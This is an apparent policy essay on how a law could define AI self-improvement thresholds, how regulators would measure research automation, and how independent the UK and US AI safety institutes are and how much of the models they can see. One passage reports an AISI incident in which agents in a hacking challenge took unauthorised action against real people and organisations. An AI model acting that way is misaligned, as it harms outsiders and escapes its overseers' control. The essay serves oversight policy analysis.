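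Kaplan works for a competitor, but his argument is convincing for research automation in particular. A company can also get more research out of a model by giving it better tools or running thousands of copies, and neither changes the model's perplexity. Perplexity would be a poor way to define a model that can replace researchers, though it might still be useful as a rough check on how fast basic models are improving.

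Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has outlined a plan to put a "speed limit" on AI improving itself, according to a headline in The Straits Times. Such a limit would give people time to understand one generation of models before the next arrived. It also fits AISI's concern that AI may advance faster than people's ability to control it.

A legal limit on the speed of AI progress would require a way to measure that speed. A regulator may learn how much better a model is only after the company has trained it, by which point the company may already have broken the limit. The regulator would also have to separate AI's contribution from other causes of progress. If a company's models improve twice as fast in a year when it has bought twice as many chips and hired many more researchers, the faster progress alone doesn't show that AI was improving itself. METR's estimate is a serious attempt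 at this kind of measurement, but a company facing a large fine would challenge its assumptions.

### A threshold in one sentence

Suppose a legislature wrote the following sentence, and gave a regulator the power to restrict any model that met it:

> A model crosses the threshold if it can carry out substantially all of the research needed to develop a more capable successor, without a person choosing or correcting its work.

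The sentence avoids some of the problems in the companies' wording. It does not depend on what researchers could do in 2024 or on what Anthropic expects of its junior staff. Because it says "can" and "substantially all", a company cannot avoid the threshold by keeping a person involved in work the AI could do, or by pointing to a minor task that a person still does, such as ordering chips.

Suppose the regulator used TasteVal to decide that Opus 5.5 had crossed the threshold. The developer would appeal, and it would probably win on the words "substantially all". People chose TasteVal's eight tasks, so the study did not test whether the model could decide what was worth researching. A separate coding agent also ran the experiments, while the statute refers to what "a model" can do. The regulator could reply that the coding agent is AI too, which is a fair point about the danger but a weaker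 argument about the statute's wording. A judge could see the gap between the test and the statute without deciding any scientific question.

Anthropic's figure of 26% would not support the decision, because it is far below "substantially all". The figure might understate what the models *can* do if the company has been cautious about letting them work alone, but the regulator would need evidence of that.

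The regulator would also have to address Epoch's results. An American court could set the decision aside if the regulator ignored them. A court in either country would probably accept the explanation that Epoch had tested different models and that invention is only one part of research.

The developer would be least likely to win if it disputed only the science. If its expert calculated that Opus 5.5 was 1.8 times as efficient as the best human attempt, and the regulator's expert put the figure at 2.3, the judge would very likely leave the choice to the regulator.

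A regulator could also face a legal challenge for deciding not to act. Suppose it relied on Epoch's test to conclude that Fable 5 was below the threshold. A campaign group, if a court would hear it, could point out that the definition requires a more capable successor and does not mention a new training method. A company can often build a better model by applying known methods with more data and chips, and a model that did this on its own would meet the definition even if it developed no new methods.

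The phrase "a more capable successor" would also be disputed. A successor that is 1% better at a single task is more capable in some sense, and on that reading an ordinary engineering tool might qualify. The drafters could require a large improvement, but they would then need a way to measure it, which would bring back the dispute about perplexity.

"Can" is also uncertain, because what a model can do depends on what else the company provides. A model that fails with ten chips might succeed with ten thousand, and one that fails alone might succeed as a team of agents. Jackson, in *Drawing the Line on Recursive Self-Improvement*, a post for the Institute for Security and Technology, asks which "configurations" call for stronger safeguards. It would be better for a law to cover configurations than the model alone, so the drafters could replace "a model" with "a model, or several models working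 together, with the tools and computing power available to the developer". This would also defeat the developer's argument about the coding agent.

Legislators could go further and require AISI or CAISI to publish, before any test, the methods that would count as proof. A developer would then know what its model had to do to cross the threshold. Its appeal would mostly concern whether the testers had followed the methods, and it could no longer easily argue that the test did not match the statute. But the institute would in effect set the threshold, and lobbying would start while it was writing the methods.

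### A number or a judgement

A vaguely worded threshold could still survive in court. A British court would have to interpret it as best it could. American courts can strike down a law that is too vague for people to know what it forbids, but they are stricter about criminal laws than about civil rules for businesses, which can hire lawyers and ask the regulator what the rules mean. A legislature would therefore have to define the threshold more precisely if it wanted to imprison people for crossing it than if it only wanted testers to have access.

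British driving law uses both numerical limits and general standards. The Road Traffic Act 1988 makes it an offence to drive with more than a fixed amount of alcohol in one's breath. It also bans dangerous driving, which it defines as driving far below the standard of "a competent and careful driver" where the danger would be obvious to such a driver. The alcohol limit works because a machine can measure breath alcohol and decades of evidence link it to crashes. Courts judge dangerous driving case by case because no single number could cover every way of driving badly.

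A numerical rule for AI might apply when AI does at least 25% of a developer's research with only high-level human supervision. Anthropic's reported figure is 26%, one percentage point over that limit, and its lawyers would first dispute what the figure means. ai-monitor describes it as the share of research that AI *leads*, while GovAI's *What If Automating AI R&D Triggers an Intelligence Explosion?* describes it as the share that AI *completes* with high-level supervision. These descriptions are not equivalent, because a model might complete a project that a person led.

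The company could also change the result without changing its research. Suppose it counts tasks, and AI does 26 out of 100. If managers split each of the 74 human tasks in two, AI does 26 out of 174, or about 15%. The law could require companies to count hours or money instead, but an agent may do in ten minutes what takes a person a day, and somebody would have to decide how to compare the two.

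A fixed number can also go out of date before it takes effect. GovAI reports that Anthropic's share rose from 1% to 26% in five months. If a legislature had chosen a 10% limit at the start of that period because it was well above the current share, Anthropic would probably have passed it while the bill was still in committee. The legislature might then have been tempted to raise the limit just when it began to matter.

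A panel of experts could read both October studies, ask why they differed, and discount a share that a company had lowered by splitting tasks. But CSET's *When AI Builds AI* (2026), the report of a July 2025 expert workshop, records disagreement as well as consensus on how far automation could go. Developers would find it hard to predict what a divided panel would decide, and a government that disliked one panel's conclusions could appoint different people to the next.

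The choice of experts would also matter a great deal. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025, it relied partly on a survey of 18 of its own staff who used the model heavily, none of whom thought it could replace a junior researcher. They probably knew the model's weaknesses better than any outsider, but they worked for the company that wanted to release it.

The law should use a numerical threshold where a mistake would do little harm and a regulator's judgement where it would do a lot. A developer that passed 25% could be required to report this and give an institute access to its models and research records. If the figure was really 23%, the company would have lost some time and privacy. An order to stop the research could cost it billions, so the regulator should have to show that people are no longer needed or can no longer follow the work, and give reasons that a court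 can examine. Under such a law, Anthropic's 26% figure would have given testers access by August. On the evidence published since then, an order to stop would probably have been overturned on appeal.

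## Whether the institutes are independent and see enough to decide

A company appealing against an order to stop its research would also ask who wrote the finding, who could have changed it, and what the testers saw. A judge has less reason to trust a finding that a politician's staff edited, or one based on tests of an older model than the company uses. CAISI's main weakness is political control over what it publishes, while AISI's is that the US government can interrupt its access to American models. Neither institute is guaranteed access to models that a company uses only internally.

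### How courts treat rewritten and suppressed findings

American law does not require government scientists to be independent of politicians. Under *Braidwood*, a superior must even be able to block some findings that have legal force. But a court can reject an official's reasons if they are not the real ones. In *Department of Commerce v. New York* (2019), Commerce Secretary Wilbur Ross said he planned to ask about citizenship in the 2020 census because the Justice Department needed the answers to protect minority voters. Internal records showed that he had wanted the question from early on and that his staff had looked for another department to request it. The Supreme Court sent the decision back because his explanation "seems to have been contrived".

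A Commerce Secretary who had CAISI rewrite a finding to justify a decision he had already made would run the same risk, unless the decision was an export control order, which a court could not review in this way.

Suppression is harder to discover. In 2013 biologists at two federal wildlife agencies drafted opinions that a planned EPA rule on industrial cooling water would endanger protected species. Their superiors never approved the drafts. The EPA revised the rule, and the agencies then issued a favourable opinion. The Sierra Club, an environmental group, asked for the drafts under the Freedom of Information Act, but the Supreme Court ruled 7–2 in 2021 that the agencies could keep them secret because the drafts did not express their settled view.

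A draft CAISI finding that no senior official had approved would probably get the same protection. A judge in a damages case can sometimes override that protection, but the plaintiff first has to suspect that a draft exists.

British courts accept that ministers rely on their own staff. In the *Alconbury* case (2001), property developers and others argued that the minister who set planning policy could not also decide planning disputes, because human rights law entitles people to an independent tribunal. The House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, agreed that the minister was not independent but held that the High Court's power to review his decisions was enough protection. AISI's place inside a government department would therefore not invalidate an order based on its finding, though a judge might give the finding less weight. The government must also be candid with the court in judicial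 review, so it would struggle to hide an earlier draft that reached a different conclusion.

### CAISI's leaders and its silence

CAISI has had little stable leadership in 2026. The government hired a director in April and fired them within days, according to an Associated Press report that ABC News carried in November. The next director, Chris Fall, resigned after three months (Stanciuc, 2026, *Head of America's AI safety agency resigns after three months*), and he had no permanent replacement by November.

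White House officials have taken a larger part in running CAISI. According to Reuters, which cited The Information, Lutnick invited Michael Kratsios, the science policy director, and Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director, to co-manage the center around April. By October the administration was planning to move three of the center's senior officials to the White House, where they would report to Kratsios and Cairncross. The Associated Press described a looser arrangement in November. Two former officials, who spoke anonymously to protect people still working there, said the center's officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office.

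A formal transfer would leave a record of who was in charge, which matters to anyone who later has to defend a finding. If the arrangement is informal, it may be impossible to say who approved the finding or asked for changes.

The administration's explanation, which a White House official gave to The Information, is that problems in working with the Commerce Department had shown the need to bring the center's leaders closer to the White House's decisions on AI. This is plausible because CAISI had only a marginal role in the discussion in June, when the government took Fable and Mythos offline. The White House did not answer the Associated Press's specific questions about the center, and instead said in a statement that President Trump had set up a Super Intelligence Force and asked his science advisers for a report on risks.

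Critics told the Associated Press that officials might alter or mute the center's findings to please the technology industry. No public evidence shows that anyone has altered a finding, but the evidence of muting is stronger. Hsiao (2026), citing The Wall Street Journal, reported in *Trump administration reportedly halts public AI capability reports amid national security push* that the administration directed the center in June to stop publishing reports on what leading models can do. In August, members of Congress began asking why, and the reports had not resumed by November.

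The risk of helping hackers may be a good reason to cut details of a model's hacking ability from the reports, as governments do with other sensitive reports, but it doesn't explain stopping the reports altogether. CAISI still publishes guidance on how to measure AI systems, but outsiders can't learn what happened when it tested one.

### Who controls AISI's findings

AISI has no more legal protection than CAISI. Its directors, Henry de Zoete and Nate Burnikell, work for a government department, which by law must generally appoint officials on merit after fair and open competition, and this makes it hard for a minister to install an ally. De Zoete advised the Conservative prime minister Rishi Sunak on AI and now runs the institute under a Labour prime minister, so party loyalty does not seem to decide who gets the job.

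No statute gives AISI a right to publish anything. Ministers can keep a report private, and the Civil Service Code forbids officials to release it without authority. A member of the public could request it under the Freedom of Information Act 2000, but the government could rely on exemptions for national security, commercial interests and the development of policy. AISI also said in 2024 that it would publish only some of its results and would hold back confidential or sensitive information.

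The AI Security Institute (AISI) has published bad news about its own work. Its *Incident Report* of 4 August 2026 describes a hacking challenge for AI agents that went wrong a week earlier. In 10 of 122 runs, an agent took unauthorised action against real people and organisations on the internet. AISI's security team noticed unusual data leaving its systems and contained the incident within about an hour of discovering it. The incident must have been embarrassing for a body that tests AI for safety, and AISI could probably have disclosed much less about it.

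AISI's November letter to Andy Burnham is limited evidence of the institute's independence, because it supported the international agreement he wanted. His office published the letter, and he publicly cited its conclusion on recursive self-improvement, as AIAIAI.FYI's *UK PM Andy Burnham warns AI could advance faster than humans can* (2026) noted. A finding that embarrassed him would be a harder test, for example that a model the government had just bought for hospitals was unsafe.

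Parliament has dealt with a similar problem in economic forecasting. Chancellors used to publish the Treasury's forecasts, which tended to favour them. The Office for Budget Responsibility (OBR) took over in 2010, and an Act of 2011 gave it "complete discretion" in how it works, a duty to publish its reports, and a right to see the government information it needs. The Chancellor appoints its head, but only with the consent of a Commons committee.

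In September 2022 Kwasi Kwarteng, then Chancellor, announced large tax cuts without a forecast from the Office for Budget Responsibility (OBR), although the OBR had offered to prepare one. Investors sold British government debt, and he lost his job within weeks. An Act of 2024 now requires the OBR to report on its own initiative if a Chancellor does this again. AISI would need a similar right, or a minister could avoid an unwelcome finding by never asking for one. The OBR is a less helpful comparison on access to information, because its right covers information that the government already holds, while AISI needs information that belongs to companies.

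In the United States, a fixed publication date might protect CAISI's findings better than job protection for its director would. President Trump dismissed the Commissioner of Labor Statistics in August 2025, hours after her bureau published weak employment figures. The figures were already public because the bureau releases them on a schedule set in advance. Congress could require CAISI to publish each finding, with secrets removed, a set number of days after sending it to officials.

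### What the agreements let testers see

NIST announced the first American testing agreements, with OpenAI and Anthropic, in August 2024. It said they would provide access to "major new models" before and after public release, and include joint research on risks and how to reduce them. In May 2026 the outlet that Hsiao writes for reported that Google, Microsoft and xAI would also give the US government access to unreleased models.

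Britain's memorandums of understanding with Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind are voluntary and create no legal duty to hand over a model. AISI therefore relies on "the goodwill of frontier labs" (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026, *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*). Compulsory access would need legislation, and neither Parliament nor Congress has passed the bills that would provide it.

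Developers have sometimes voluntarily given AISI much more access than ordinary customers get. According to its incident report, AISI tests models with some of their safety filters switched off and with access to the open internet. In 2025 OpenAI also gave it access to safeguards that were still in development. Switching off the filters matters because a model that refuses to write an attack may still be able to write one, and the filters would hide that from a tester who could not remove them.

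However, both governments' arrangements developed around public releases, and research automation would appear first in a model that the company had not released and might never release. NIST's outline covers new models "prior to" their public release, so a company could argue that it does not apply to a model it has no plans to sell. The company could still offer the model, and early access may include models already in use inside the company. But if the company refuses, neither institute has an obvious promise to hold it to.

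The gap may soon matter a great deal. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) reports that more than two dozen people said AI's power was outrunning human control. It also reports that many employees at Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believe their companies' strongest internal models can be released safely, and that staff are debating whether to keep future models for internal use only. Anthropic replied that keeping a model internal does not make it safe. If that is right, a rule that brings in testers only before release gives them the least access to the models that most worry the companies' own staff.

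Access to the model alone would not be enough for a finding about research automation. Testers would also need:

- the tools and agents that the company's researchers use with it;
- enough computing power to run realistic experiments;
- records of who chose each project, and how often people corrected the model's work;
- a chance to question the researchers in private.

Without the company's records, testers can show that a model does well on the tasks they set, but they can't tell what share of the company's research the model does. In its letter, AISI relied on the companies' figures for that share, as any outsider would have to.

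Limited access weakens some findings more than others. If a model completes a difficult experiment with poor tools, it has the ability. If it fails, the testers learn much less, because it might have succeeded with the company's own set-up. Testers therefore need fuller access to find that a model is below a threshold than to find that it has a particular ability. They also need full access to find that a model can do substantially all of a company's research, because they have to know what all of that research includes.

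An institute can protect itself by recording what it asked for and did not get. Judges in both countries can sometimes assume that evidence a party withholds would have hurt its case. They would be less willing to do so here, because a company that turns down a voluntary test has broken no duty. The record would at least prevent the company from presenting a low score as proof that its model is safe.

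### Washington asks to go first

AISI's agreements gave it little protection in September 2026. The White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with AISI until the US government had tested them, according to *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026). The request came from Cairncross's office. A senior official told Politico that the aim was to make sure American systems were secure before partners received the models. The official said the request was made "because they're American companies" and that this had been the policy for every new frontier model.

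The security argument has some merit. A model that is very good at finding software flaws may find them in American government systems, and it is reasonable to want to fix those flaws before foreign officials, even friendly ones, can use the model. That would justify a short head start for American officials, whereas the argument that the companies are American would justify a delay of any length.

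Anthropic appears to have complied. It released its Mythos 5.1 model only to a group of American organisations and did not give it to AISI, but said it was working with the US government to widen access as fast as possible. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) reports that this was the second time in a month that Anthropic had not submitted a model to AISI. De Zoete acknowledged that AISI had not had access to Mythos 5.1.

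By 11 October the administration had reversed the request. *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (The Straits Times, 2026), citing the Telegraph, reported that American developers could again give AISI early access without getting into trouble with their own government. Cavanaugh and Camilleri put the interruption at 17 days, the time between the Politico and Telegraph reports. AISI must have waited longer for Mythos 5.1, because Anthropic was already withholding it when Politico's story appeared.

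The reversal restored AISI's position but did not strengthen it. The White House needed no statute to make the request or to drop it, so it could make the same request again. The companies had an obvious reason to listen after what happened to Fable. In practice, AISI now needs the developer to agree and the US government at least not to object.

Cavanaugh and Camilleri think AISI could be an "honest broker" on technical questions, partly because it belongs to neither AI superpower. That role will be difficult for an institute that needs one superpower's permission to see the most important models, particularly if it has to report something the US government would rather keep quiet.

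### Budgets and staff

In 2025, AISI reported on its website a budget of £66 million a year and more than 100 technical staff. At recent exchange rates, that budget is between eight and nine times CAISI's $10 million. A statement from the Software & Information Industry Association in Senator Young's office's *Future of AI Innovation* (2026) says that AISI has ten times CAISI's staff and funding. The association was supporting a bill to codify CAISI and had reason to stress the gap, but its funding figure is roughly right.

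CAISI's budget is small for the work it would have to do. If each employee costs $250,000 a year with overheads, $10 million pays for 40 people and leaves nothing for computing power. Testing whether a model can do AI research is unusually expensive, because the model has to run real experiments, often many times. A developer's lawyer would ask how many people worked on a finding, for how long, and with how many chips.

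Shared software helps a little. AISI gives away Inspect, its program for running tests on AI models, and other national institutes and independent evaluators, including some in the United States, use it. CAISI therefore does not have to build all its testing software itself. A second team with access to the same model could also repeat a disputed test, which would persuade a judge more than any assurance that the first team was independent.

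The better-funded institute does not have better access, though. The September request cut off its access and left the other institute with the first look at every new American model.

### Being heard and being believed

Supporters of CAISI's move towards the White House told the Associated Press that it could bring the center more prominence and perhaps more money. Britain gives them a good precedent. AISI's directors wrote to the Prime Minister on a Sunday, and he was acting on their letter the next day. An outside research group with the same evidence might have waited months for a meeting. In June, by contrast, CAISI had expertise that US officials needed, but they seem to have decided without it.

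Fewer people will believe CAISI's conclusions if it reports to officials whose job is to keep America ahead in AI. If it cleared a model, a foreign government would reasonably wonder whether the testing had been thorough. People could discount a warning too. The administration has already had a bitter dispute with Anthropic, so a finding against one of Anthropic's models could look like revenge even if the testing was excellent, and the company's lawyers would ask for every message between the testers and the White House.

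Officials can see a finding before publication without having the power to block it. The OBR shows its forecasts to the Treasury before a budget, then publishes them whether or not the Chancellor likes them. AISI and CAISI could likewise show officials a summary and then publish it, leaving out dangerous details and trade secrets. The summary would name the model, the tests, the result, and anything the company refused to show. At present ministers can stop AISI from publishing such a summary, and the US administration has apparently already stopped CAISI from doing so.
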